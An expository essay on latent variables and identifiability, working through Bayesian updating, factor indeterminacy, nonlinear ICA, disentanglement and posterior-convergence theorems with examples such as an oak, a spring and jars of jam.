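# Latent variables in world models, and how far sense data can reveal them

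## What is a latent variable, and what does it mean to infer one?

A latent variable is a quantity in someone's picture of the world that they never observe directly, so they have to work out its value from other things. Examples include whether a student is bright, the mass of the Sun, and whether the person across the table is happy. In *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, Bollen (2002) traces the general idea, that what people see has unseen causes, at least as far back as religion. Statisticians later gave the idea a precise form, and philosophers who study evidence and belief use much the same formal tools. A recurring question is how much an observer can learn about such quantities from sense data alone.

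John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, claims in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that even a perfect Bayesian reasoner could not deduce the true position of every atom in a tree from a video feed. Such a reasoner has unlimited computing power and makes no mistakes, so if he is right, the video must lack the necessary information. Whether he is right depends on how many arrangements of atoms would produce the same video. Before counting them, we need to know what a Bayesian does with a video and what counts as deducing the atoms' positions.

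### Trees are latent too

Suppose a camera pointed at an oak sends a watcher a grid of brightness values, one per pixel, many times a second. These values are observables, which are variables whose values the watcher receives directly. (For a human, Wentworth counts the photons reaching the eye and the vibrations reaching the ear as the raw data.) Everything else the watcher believes about the scene belongs to their world model, a probability model of how the world produces what they sense. The variables in this model that the watcher doesn't receive directly are latent variables. They include the trunk, the wind, the far side of the crown and, if the watcher knows some chemistry, the molecules in the wood.

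A tree is a latent variable even when it is in plain view. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an essay that works through Wentworth's ideas, explains why with the example of a ball. The general concept of a ball is a loose bundle of facts (balls are roundish, they fly through the air in one piece, they tend to bounce), and nobody can see or hold a concept. A particular ball is latent too, because only patches of colour and perhaps some pressure on the fingers reach the brain, which puts the ball together from them. The brain infers the oak in the same way. The oak's atoms are also inferred, but the pixels constrain the oak more tightly, since a single frame is usually enough to tell a tree from a lamp post.

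*How We Picture Bayesian Agents* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024) argues that latent variables make a model far more compact than a record of which pixels go with which. Bark, leaves, wood and roots keep turning up together. A model could store every one of those correlations separately, or it could include one variable, "tree-ness", that accounts for all of them. When a child asks why things with bark also have roots, a parent might reply that it's because they are trees.

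Latent variables can make a model more economical, but people have some choice about whether to use them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that one person can model the rolls of a loaded die as resulting from an unknown bias, while another can model them as a long series of rolls with complicated correlations and no bias variable, and both will make the same predictions. Some people's models also contain spirits, which probably correspond to nothing in the world. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the question of what a latent variable in someone's model corresponds to in the world, if anything.

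Inference relies mainly on the part of the world model called the sensor model, which gives the probability of each possible reading for each possible state of the world. For the oak, it covers how sunlight scatters off a leaf, how the lens bends that light, and how much random noise the camera chip adds. The sensor model goes from causes to readings, so an observer has to reason backward through it to learn about the causes.

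*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows how much inference depends on the sensor model. The paper is about getting an AI system to report honestly on things its developers cannot see. In the example, a system answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. One day the wind gauge jams and gives "no wind" whatever the weather. A system that knows about the jam should ignore the gauge and rely on how windy the place usually is and on what the other measurements suggest. The station's report still contains a wind reading in the same format as the day before, but the sensor model has changed, so a reading that used to be good evidence about the wind is now no evidence about it.

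### One inference, with numbers

Whether the oak has rot inside its trunk is a latent variable with only two values. The watcher cannot see into the trunk but can see whether the foliage is thin. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Before looking, the watcher gives rot a probability of 0.1, which is called the prior. In the sensor model, a rotten oak has thin foliage with probability 0.6 and a sound one with probability 0.2, because drought and insects thin out healthy trees as well. The probability of the data if a hypothesis is true is called the likelihood of that hypothesis. The watcher then looks up and sees that the foliage is thin.

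It helps to imagine a thousand oaks. A hundred have rot, and 60 of those have thin foliage. The other nine hundred are sound, and 180 of those have thin foliage. That makes 240 thin oaks, of which 60 are rotten, or one in four. Bayes' theorem does the same sum in symbols:

P(rot | thin) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25

The result is the posterior, the probability of rot given the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the procedure, which philosophers call conditionalization, in two steps. The reasoner first assigns zero probability to every possibility that conflicts with the evidence (here, the 760 oaks with full foliage), then scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor until they sum to one.

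So thin foliage makes rot two and a half times as probable as before, but rot is still the less likely hypothesis. The watcher can't improve on this by thinking harder, because 0.25 is the correct probability of rot given this prior, this sensor model and this one observation. Anyone who claimed to be certain that the tree was rotten, or that it was sound, would be making an error. Inferring a latent variable, in the Bayesian sense, means moving from a prior to a posterior. Deducing it is much harder, because all the probability has to end up on one value. Wentworth denies that the atoms can be deduced in this sense.

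The ideal Bayesian is a reasoner who carries out this procedure perfectly over every hypothesis at once. Nobody reasons this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the ideal requires probabilities that are precise to potentially infinitely many digits and fit together exactly, as well as complete certainty about every logical truth. Critics object that people have no duty to follow norms they cannot possibly meet. This objection is fair when Bayesianism is offered as advice, but it has much less force when the ideal is used to find out where a limit on inference comes from.

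Einstein's experience in 1915 illustrates the difference. He had just developed general relativity when he calculated that it entailed a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory did not. The data were at least fifty years old, but his confidence in the theory rightly rose, entirely because he had worked out one of its consequences. An ideal Bayesian with general relativity among its hypotheses would have known all the consequences from the start, so it would have gained nothing from the calculation. If such a reasoner is still unsure about something, more reasoning won't help, and the missing information has to come from new data or from the prior.

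The prior is a weak spot. Nothing about the foliage justified the watcher's starting value of 0.1, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians disagree about whether anything beyond internal consistency constrains the choice of prior.

### How much the foliage tells the watcher

"Informs without settling" covers everything from a faint hint to near certainty, so it helps to measure uncertainty in bits, using entropy. An unseen flip of a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a variable whose value is known has an entropy of zero. For a variable with several possible values, entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of those values. At the prior of 0.1, rot has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is less than the coin's because "sound" has a probability of 0.9.

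Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about one variable that learning another removes on average. A particular observation can still increase uncertainty. Thin foliage more than doubles the probability of rot, to 0.25, and raises the entropy from 0.47 to 0.81 bits. Full foliage would have lowered the probability to about 0.05 and the entropy to 0.30 bits. Since full foliage has a probability of 0.76 and thin foliage 0.24, the expected entropy after a look at the crown is 0.42 bits. The mutual information between foliage and rot is the difference between 0.47 and 0.42, or about 0.05 bits, so looking at the crown removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty on average.

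The mutual information between an observation and a latent variable cannot exceed the uncertainty about the observation's outcome before it is made. A yes-or-no look at the foliage therefore yields at most one bit on average, however good the sensor model is.

### Latent for whom?

Statisticians have never agreed on one definition of a latent variable, and Bollen reviews the main candidates. Some authors call a variable latent if nobody can measure it even in principle. Bollen objects that this presupposes knowledge of the future, since someone may later invent a way to measure it. Under another popular definition, local independence, a latent variable fully explains the associations among the observed variables, so they become independent of each other once its value is fixed.

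Bollen objects to the local independence definition using the example of a questionnaire meant to measure people's morale and sense of belonging. If a respondent's answer to one question influences their answer to the next, the answers remain associated even among people with identical morale and belonging. By that definition, morale and belonging are then no longer latent variables, merely because of the order of the questions. Bollen proposes a simpler definition, that a variable is latent in a given sample if the sample lacks values for it in at least some cases. Temperature, for example, was latent before there were accurate thermometers, but mostly wasn't afterwards.

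Friedl and colleagues also define "latent" relative to an agent's decision. The variables the agent can access immediately for that decision are observable, and all others are latent. In their diagrams, an arrow runs from each observable variable to the decision, so giving the agent a new instrument means adding an arrow.

Friedl and colleagues use Neptune as a historical example. The planet is too faint to see with the naked eye, but astronomers noticed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and inferred that another planet was pulling on it. At that stage, Neptune was a latent variable in their model of the solar system. In September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin Observatory's telescope at the region where the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had calculated the planet should be. He found it about one degree from the predicted position, according to *That Star Is Not on the Map*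 (2021), a history of the German side of the discovery. On Friedl and colleagues' account, Neptune was now observable for Galle but still latent for everyone without a telescope.

This example slightly overstates what a telescope can show. Galileo observed Neptune in 1613, as *That Star Is Not on the Map* also records, but did not recognise it as a planet. A telescope shows a point of light in a certain place. Galle had to infer that the light came from a planet beyond Uranus, and he could do so confidently because he had Le Verrier's prediction. On the strict usage, where only things like pixel brightness count as observables, Neptune stayed latent for Galle too, though with a posterior so close to one that the distinction hardly mattered. Bollen similarly concedes that a thermometer reading isn't quite the temperature, but treats the error as small enough to ignore. The looser usage does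 no harm in astronomy or psychology, but it causes trouble when the question is what sense data can establish, because it counts the most reliable inferences as data.

Two observers with the same observables can also differ in what they can infer. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. The sizes and shapes of nearby objects are latent for both. The operator cannot interpret the raw laser points, but the drone's software can estimate the shapes well because it has a better model of how objects produce such points.

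### Four kinds of fact about atoms

The oak's atoms are latent for anyone with an ordinary camera. But "facts at the atomic level" is a loose phrase, and it runs together at least four kinds of question that somebody might hope to answer from a video:

- Where are the particular atoms? The complete arrangement of a system's particles is its microstate, and the microstate of an oak changes constantly as its atoms jostle about.
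- What are the constants? One example is the number of atoms in a gram of carbon, which is about 5 × 10²².
- How is a kind of matter typically arranged? Cellulose, a main component of wood, consists of long chains of linked glucose units, and this is as true of pines as of oaks.
- Which laws hold? These include the forces that atoms exert on one another and the way they move in response.

The answers differ mostly because more depends on some facts than on others. Hardly anything outside a twig depends on the exact position of one of its carbon atoms, so hardly any observation bears on it, and anything an observer did learn would soon be out of date. The number of atoms in a gram is the same in every twig every day, so evidence about it can accumulate from anywhere. The structure of cellulose is more like that constant than like an atom's position, because a careful study of one sample tells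 a chemist a good deal about the rest. Laws apply to everything in view, but two different laws can give the same results for every case an observer has seen.

Wentworth's sentence is only about positions. An observer who could never locate a single carbon atom in the oak might still accurately estimate how many carbon atoms a gram contains.

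## When do data settle the value of a latent variable?

An observer can fail to learn a latent quantity because they have too little data, or because the data are of a kind that would leave the question open however much of it they collected. Statisticians separate the two cases with the idea of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when no two of its values give the same probabilities for all possible data. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, state this formally for a model with parameter θ, where P_θ(x) is the probability that the model gives to data x:

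if P_θ₁(x) = P_θ₂(x) for every possible x, then θ₁ = θ₂.

The condition depends only on the model, so if it fails, no estimation method can solve the problem. Their example is a coin toss. For a real coin, the parameter is the probability of heads, and enough tosses will reveal it. But a computer could simulate the coin by drawing a hidden number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reporting heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 3 with a standard deviation of 6. A million tosses would give a precise estimate of the ratio but could not determine μ.

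Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to every possible set of data from a given source. Data from another source may still distinguish them. For example, anyone who could read the hidden numbers in the computer's memory would soon learn both μ and σ.

An identifiable quantity can remain unsettled. The rot in the oak is identifiable because rotten and sound trees have different chances of thin foliage, so an endless series of independent observations would show whether the oak is rotten. But the oak has only one crown, and looking at it again doesn't add an independent observation, so the watcher's probability of rot stays at 0.25.

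### What a film of a spring leaves out

A block of mass m slides back and forth without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness k. When the block is a distance x from its resting place, the spring pulls it back with a force kx, so by Newton's second law its acceleration is −(k/m)x. Mass and stiffness enter the equation only as the ratio k/m, so filming the block can reveal only that ratio.

A block of mass m = 1 kilogram on a spring of stiffness k = 10 newtons per metre takes 2π/√10 seconds, or about 1.99, to complete one full swing. A block twice as heavy on a spring twice as stiff takes exactly as long. If both blocks start from the same place with the same velocity, their motions stay identical, and no camera, however sharp, could distinguish them. Hanging each block from its spring and measuring the stretch would not help either, because the stretch is mg/k (where g is the acceleration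 due to gravity), which is 0.98 metres in both cases.

The film rules out every pair of stiffness and mass with the wrong ratio, such as a stiffness of 10 with a mass of 2. The remaining pairs lie on a line, and a Bayesian's beliefs about where on that line the true pair is have to come from the prior.

### Three tests and one ability

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils' scores on different school tests were correlated, and explained this by a general ability he called g. His idea grew into factor analysis. In its simplest form, each score is the pupil's ability multiplied by a number called the test's loading, plus a part unique to that test. If scores and ability all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

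Two tests alone don't determine the loadings, a problem like the one in the spring example. A correlation of 0.49 could come from loadings of 0.7 and 0.7, or from 0.5 and 0.98. James Steiger (1994), in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's*, lists two tests with one factor among the cases where the sizes of the unique parts are never identifiable. A third test solves this problem. If all three pairs of tests correlate at 0.49, the loadings must all be 0.7 (or all −0.7, which only reverses the ability scale).

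So suppose a psychologist has tested so many pupils that the loadings are known exactly. How able is one particular pupil? Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, gives the general formula for ρ², the share of the factor's variance that the observables predict. For a single factor it reduces to

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of λ² / (1 − λ²) over the tests and λ is a test's loading.

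Each test with a loading of 0.7 contributes 0.49/0.51, or 0.96, to S, so three such tests give S = 2.88 and ρ² = 0.74. They leave the other 26% of the variance in ability unexplained. For a pupil who scores one standard deviation above average on all three, the best estimate of ability is 1.06, with a standard deviation of 0.51. The pupil's true ability may be anywhere from barely above average to two standard deviations above it.

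This goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, because more than one list of abilities, with one number for each pupil, meets every requirement of the model. We can make one by taking the best estimate for each pupil and adding a random number, drawn independently of the scores and with just enough spread to supply the missing 26% of the variance. The list then has a variance of 1, correlates at 0.7 with each test, and leaves the unique parts uncorrelated with one another, as the model requires. Subtracting the same random numbers from the best estimates gives a second list that also meets every requirement.

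The two lists share the estimate, which contributes ρ² to their correlation, and have opposite random parts, which contribute −(1 − ρ²). Their correlation is therefore 2ρ² − 1, which is about 0.48 for the three tests. The lists can rank two pupils with identical test scores in opposite orders. If the loadings are 0.5 instead of 0.7, S is 1, ρ² is 0.5 and the correlation is zero, yet either list could equally well be the ability that the tests measure.

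According to Peeters, the mathematician Edwin Wilson first pointed out this problem, known as factor indeterminacy, in a review of Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*. Psychologists had largely forgotten it by the time Louis Guttman extended the result to several correlated factors and supplied the index 2ρ² − 1. In *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930's and the 1970's*, Steiger (1979) found strong parallels between the arguments of his own day and a debate from around 1930 that had been forgotten as factor analysis became popular.

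The participants never agreed on what the result means. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that it merely reflects a posterior with some spread, and that a careful analyst should simply report the spread. In 1996 Michael Maraun sided with those who took the rival lists at face value. Peeters also thinks that appealing to the posterior restates the problem without resolving it. Both camps would give the same figure for how much three tests reveal about a pupil. They disagree about whether there is a single ability of which each pupil has a definite amount, and the scores would be the same either way. If there is, the pupil's ability is like the rot in the oak, a fact that the evidence does not fully determine. If "the ability" only means whatever satisfies the model, then infinitely many variables qualify, and there is no single answer to how much of it a pupil has.

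Steiger stresses that testing more pupils does not reduce the indeterminacy, because the argument already assumed perfect knowledge of the population. Adding more tests does reduce it. With ten tests of loading 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between two valid lists rises to 0.81, with twenty to 0.90, and with a hundred to 0.98. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy disappears as the number of tests approaches infinity, and concludes that the factor model suits data with very many variables better than it suits the usual questionnaire. Steiger objects to appeals to this limit because they assume that unwritten tests would measure the same factor as the existing ones, and he knows of no non-circular way to define that endless supply. His objection is stronger for ability tests than for a camera pointed at an oak, where optics gives an independent reason to think that thousands of pixels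 depend on the same trunk.

### Turning the axes

A model with two or more latent variables can also leave it open which variables they are. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, a paper on learned world models, imagine a robot that has to slide a cup across a table without touching a nearby knife. Let s₁ be the position of the cup and s₂ the position of the knife, and suppose that they vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define two new variables:

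u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2.

This transformation rotates the axes by 45 degrees. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on s₁² + s₂², the squared distance from the origin, which the rotation does not change. So u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians.

Any sensor reading that depends on the cup and the knife can also be written in terms of u₁ and u₂ by adjusting the weights. For example, the cup's position is (u₁ − u₂)/√2. A model whose latent variables are the cup and the knife therefore gives every reading the same probability as a model whose latent variables are the blends u₁ and u₂. The same is true of blends made with any other angle of rotation. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) calls this equivalence the primary source of non-identification in factor analysis.

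Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. Means, variances and covariances fully describe Gaussian data. Ten readings have 55 variances and covariances, but the matrix that turns ten latent variables into ten readings has 100 entries.

A robot that has learned the blends would predict its camera's readings as well as one that has learned the objects. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, the first robot has trouble when it acts, because changing one of its variables moves both the cup and the knife.

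The same symmetry can make it impossible to tell cause from effect. If two standardized Gaussian variables correlate at 0.6, the models "second = 0.6 × first + noise" and "first = 0.6 × second + noise" have equal likelihoods, as Hyvärinen and colleagues show. No amount of passive data on those two variables will therefore help us choose between the models.

All of this depends on the positions following a bell curve. Suppose instead that the cup and the knife are each equally likely to be anywhere along a fixed stretch of table. Plotted against each other, their positions fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees stands it on one corner, and the rotated coordinates u₁ and u₂ are not independent, because u₂ must be close to zero whenever u₁ is near either end of its range. An analyst who searches for independent variables will therefore find the original ones. Independent component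 analysis uses this idea to separate signals that have been added together in different proportions, although it can't recover their order, sign or scale. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the proof that it works to Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

### When the mixing can bend

Independent component analysis assumes that each reading is a weighted sum of the latent variables. Pixel values rarely fit this assumption. When a cup moves an inch to the left, some pixels darken, others brighten and most stay the same. But if the mixing can be any smooth, reversible function, independence alone is not enough to pick out the right variables.

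Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that data cannot settle the values of latent variables if the mixing function is unrestricted, because there are always infinitely many solutions. A later paper, *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018), summarizes the construction used to show this, in which for any two variables there is a function of both that is independent of the first.

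Height and weight, which are strongly correlated, show why independence alone cannot identify hidden sources. Suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height. Height and this percentile together determine both original measurements, so they qualify as two independent sources of the data. But weight and the percentile of height among people of the same weight also qualify. Any observed variable can be treated as a hidden source in this way, so requiring the sources to be independent does not determine which variables they are.

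Restrictions on the mixing can help. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), an earlier conference version, showed that if the mixing preserves angles and there are only two variables, the solution is unique up to a rotation. But applying this result requires a reason to believe that the mixing preserves angles.

Twenty years later, machine-learning researchers were training neural networks to find "disentangled" representations of images, in which each variable tracks one feature, such as an object's shape or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that images alone are not enough to find such a representation. For any set of two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways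 to scramble the variables so that every new variable depends on every old one but the joint distribution stays the same. If the function that produces images from the variables is adjusted to undo the scrambling, each scrambled set gives the same distribution of images as the original.

The square from the previous example can be scrambled in this way. Suppose we use percentiles to stretch each side of the square into a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud, and then reverse the stretching. The points fill the same square as evenly as before, but each coordinate is now a blend of the cup and the knife. The corners revealed the rotation in the linear case, but they don't here. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) says that even infinite data would not help.

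Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice among six methods, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. These experiments are now old and are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The theorem still holds, but it covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, so it doesn't rule out a method succeeding when its built-in assumptions happen to match how the images were produced. Much of the later work is a search for such assumptions.

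### A question that can only be asked once

Everything so far concerns an observer who only watches. Experimenting can provide more data, but an experiment can also destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. The mathematician Edward Moore described machines for which this happens in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956).

A box with four internal states, A, B, C and D, is enough to show the effect. A lamp on the box is lit in state D and dark in the others, and there are two buttons:

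| Current state | After the red button | After the blue button |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | C |
| B | A | C |
| C | D | D |
| D | B | B |

An experimenter who knows this table wants to find out which state the box is in. The lamp is dark, so the state is A, B or C. If they press red and the lamp lights up, the box was in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so its later behaviour can't show which. If they press blue instead and the lamp stays dark, the box was in A or B, and it is now in C either way. So if the box started in A, the experimenter can never find that out, whatever sequence of buttons they press.

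Yet every pair of starting states can be told apart by some experiment. Red separates A from B, blue separates A from C, and either button separates B from C. So no two starting states are observationally equivalent if the experimenter may choose either button, but pressing one uses up the only chance to press the other. Two identical boxes in the same starting state would solve this problem, because the experimenter could press red on one and blue on the other, and only A would give a lit lamp on the first and a dark one on the second. This solution isn't available to an observer of a unique object at a unique moment, who has no identical copy to test.

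### What can be added

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists several kinds of structure that can make nonlinear latent variables identifiable, including dependence over time, auxiliary variables and interventions. The cup and knife examples show how each works in the simpler linear case.

Observations over time help if the latent variables change at different rates. Suppose the knife moves slowly, so that its position correlates at 0.9 with its position a second later, while the cup moves quickly and has a correlation of only 0.1. At any single instant, the blends u₁ and u₂ are still independent. But u₁ correlates with the value of u₂ one second later, at (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4, whereas the cup's position doesn't help predict where the knife will be. An observer can use this difference to tell the blends from the actual positions. If both objects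 had the same correlation over time, the correlation between u₁ and the later u₂ would be zero and the ambiguity would return. This happens in the Gaussian world that Klindt and colleagues analyse, where every latent variable has the same correlation over time, and the method they study recovers the variables only up to a rotation.

Side information can do the same. Suppose the observer knows whether each recording was made in the morning or the evening, and the knife's position varies twice as widely in the evening. The cloud of points is then round in the morning but stretched in the evening, and the blends, which were uncorrelated in the morning, have a correlation of 0.6. The time-of-day label breaks the symmetry without telling the observer where the knife was. For the spring, the useful side information is simpler. If the observer weighs the block, they can work out the stiffness from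 the film.

An observer can intervene by setting one of two correlated variables and watching the other. This settles which way the influence runs, provided nothing else changes. But the interventions have to vary. Suppose a thermostat always supplies 0.3 units of heat for each degree the room is below its target temperature. In one room, a tenth of the gap would close by itself each hour, and each unit of heat closes another degree. In a second room, a quarter of the gap would close by itself, and the heater is half as strong. In both, the gap shrinks to 0.6 of its size every hour (0.9 − 0.3 in the first, 0.75 − 0.15 in the second), so the two temperature logs are identical. Switching the heater off for an hour would reveal the difference between the rooms.

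Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a general result for linear systems with Gaussian noise whose states the learner sees only through an unknown reversible function. Their result guarantees that a model will learn what actions do only if the actions vary even when the state is the same. If this variation is small in some direction, a model can predict its training data well but be badly wrong about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

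For the block on the spring, an experimenter can fix a 1-kilogram weight to the block and film it again. With a stiffness of 10 and a block of 1 kilogram, a swing now takes 2.81 seconds. With a stiffness of 20 and a block of 2 kilograms, it takes 2.43. A few seconds of film can now distinguish two hypotheses that no film of the block alone could, but only because the experimenter knows the added weight's mass. If the weight is mislabeled and its mass is actually 2 kilograms, a stiffness of 20 and a block of 2 kilograms will also give a swing of 2.81 seconds. The experimenter will then report half the true stiffness and half the true mass, and nothing in either film will reveal the mistake.

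## What does an ideal Bayesian believe when the data cannot decide?

No film of a block on a spring can distinguish a 1-kilogram block on a spring of stiffness 10 from a 2-kilogram block on a spring of stiffness 20. An ideal Bayesian who watches the film still has a probability for each. Suppose these are the only two possibilities, and the Bayesian started with 0.7 for the light block and 0.3 for the heavy one. Both hypotheses give the film the same probability, p, so after the film the probability of the light block is

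0.7p / (0.7p + 0.3p) = 0.7.

The p cancels, and it will cancel again for the next film and for a thousand years of film after that.

The film can change the two probabilities if it rules out other hypotheses. Suppose the Bayesian starts with 0.35 for the light block, 0.15 for the heavy one, and 0.5 for a 2-kilogram block on a spring of stiffness 10, which would swing more slowly. The film rules out the slow block, so the other two probabilities rise to 0.7 and 0.3, but their ratio stays 7 to 3. Bayes' theorem multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities by the ratio of their likelihoods, which is always 1 for observationally equivalent hypotheses. So a second Bayesian who started with 0.3 for the light block and 0.7 for the heavy one will disagree with the first forever, though neither has made a mistake.

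### Two jars on one scale

An observer can also learn something about a quantity from data without ever learning its exact value. Suppose a sealed crate holds two jars of jam, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the number of grams by which each jar exceeds the weight on its label. Their priors are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). The observer can only weigh the whole crate, so each reading gives θ₁ + θ₂ plus a random error with variance 1.

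After n weighings, the variance of θ₁ is (n + 1)/(2n + 1). It falls from 1 to 0.67 after one weighing and 0.52 after ten, and approaches 1/2 as n grows. This limit arises because θ₁ is half the sum of the two excesses plus half their difference. With more weighings, the uncertainty about the sum shrinks to zero. But under this prior the difference is independent of the sum, so the weighings give no information about it. The difference keeps its prior variance of 2, and half the difference therefore has variance 2/4, or 1/2. If many weighings show that the crate is 3 grams too heavy, the best estimate of each jar's excess is 1.5 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.71 grams.

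*Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier, 1998) describes this as the lack of a "Bayesian free lunch". A Bayesian can always analyse a model that is not identifiable, provided the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to one. But for some quantities, such as the difference between the jars, the posterior is identical to the prior.

The prior and the scale together determine which quantities stay exactly as uncertain as before. Suppose the observer knows that a less reliable machine filled the second jar, and so gives θ₂ a prior variance of 4. With the same scale readings, the best estimates are now 0.6 grams for the first jar and 2.4 for the second, and the variance of θ₁ never falls below 0.8. The observer learns something about the difference between the jars, and the quantity that stays exactly as uncertain as before is 4θ₁ − θ₂.

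Someone who distrusts priors can't avoid one here by treating all values of θ₁ and θ₂ as equally likely. Once the sum is known to be 3, the possible pairs form an infinitely long line, and no probability distribution can be spread evenly over such a line.

Bayesians have disagreed about whether any of this is a problem. According to *How likelihood and identification went Bayesian*, they did not at first agree even on whether identification involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?*, a post on a statistics blog, calls a model identified in the broadest sense if its posterior is proper. By that definition, the jars would be identified under the bell-curve priors but not under the flat one. According to San Martin and Gonzalez (2010), Joseph Kadane held in the 1970s that identification is a property of the likelihood, so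 no choice of prior can create it. Only Kadane's usage fits the definition of identifiability given earlier.

Dennis Lindley held in 1971 that a lack of identifiability causes no real difficulty for Bayesians. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, says that most Bayesian statisticians have followed Lindley but that the matter is still open to debate. A proper prior always yields an answer, but a reader who sees only the final estimate of 1.5 grams cannot tell that half the original variance would remain however often anyone weighed the crate.

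Data often limit a quantity to a range. Suppose a wall hides a fifth of an oak's leaves from a camera, and half of the visible leaves are diseased. The diseased share of the whole tree must be between 0.4 (if all the hidden leaves are healthy) and 0.6 (if all are diseased). A Bayesian who considers every share of disease among the hidden leaves equally likely will spread the posterior evenly over that range, while one who expects disease to affect the whole tree equally will concentrate it near 0.5. The statistician Paul Gustafson has studied Bayesian inference in such partially identified models at length. With unlimited data, the posterior lies entirely within the range the data allow, but the prior still determines its shape inside that range.

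### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Bayesians often answer worries about priors by saying that enough data will wash out the prior's influence. Joseph Doob published the best-known theorem behind this reply in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the parameter's true value is drawn from the prior, and that an endless series of observations is then drawn independently from a distribution that depends on that value. If the parameter is identifiable, then with probability one the posterior concentrates around the true value as observations accumulate.

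The proof has two main steps. The first shows that a Bayesian's expectation of a quantity converges to some limit as the Bayesian keeps updating it. The Bayesian can never expect, on average, to revise it in a particular direction, and sequences with that property (martingales) converge under mild conditions. The second step shows that the limit is the true value, because in an infinite series of observations the frequency of every outcome reveals its probability, and those probabilities determine the value of an identifiable parameter.

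Only the second step needs identifiability. Without it, beliefs still settle, but they may settle on something other than the truth. The observer weighing the jars ends up with a stable belief about θ₁ that still has a variance of 1/2, so the fact that beliefs have stopped changing doesn't show that the inquiry has succeeded.

Sometimes identifiability fails for a trivial reason. If a batch of leaves comes from two species, swapping the names "species 1" and "species 2" doesn't change the data. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) handles this ambiguity by restricting the parameters so that each mixture has only one description, then applying Doob's theorem. This restriction loses no information about the leaves. But the same approach would be dishonest for the spring, because requiring the block to weigh 1 kilogram would remove the ambiguity by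 assuming the answer.

Even when the parameter is identifiable, Doob's theorem guarantees learning only for a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability one, and for a bad prior that set can be tiny. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair will never learn that it is biased, yet the theorem still holds for them, because they give all biased coins together a probability of zero. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) warns that this exception is less harmless than it might seem. Miller replies that the exceptions can be negligible with a well-chosen prior. For instance, in a model with finitely many parameters, a prior that is positive everywhere leaves only a set of zero volume where learning might fail. But *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) points out that the theorem gives no way to check whether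 a particular value belongs to that set. Miller adds that in models with infinitely many parameters, the exceptional set can be very large even when the prior seems sensible.

The latent variable must also stay the same while the observations come in. *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) calls this set-up the static latent model. It suits the number of atoms in a gram of carbon much better than the position of a single atom, which changes.

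In *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962), David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different theorem, about the predictions of two observers who watch the same endless sequence. If the observers give zero probability to the same events, each is certain that their predictions about the whole future will eventually become as close as anyone likes.

The condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability exactly 0.7, one observer knows this, and another has a prior spread smoothly over every bias from 0 to 1. The first observer gives probability one to the event "the long-run share of heads is exactly 0.7", and the second gives it probability zero, so the condition fails. The second observer will still learn to predict the next toss, or the next hundred, almost as well as the first. But they will keep assigning one and zero to that event however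 many tosses they see, because it depends on the whole infinite sequence.

When the condition does hold, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem guarantees agreement only about observables. The theorem applies to the two Bayesians who disagreed about the block on the spring, because they make identical predictions about every future frame from the start. They still continue to disagree about the block's mass.

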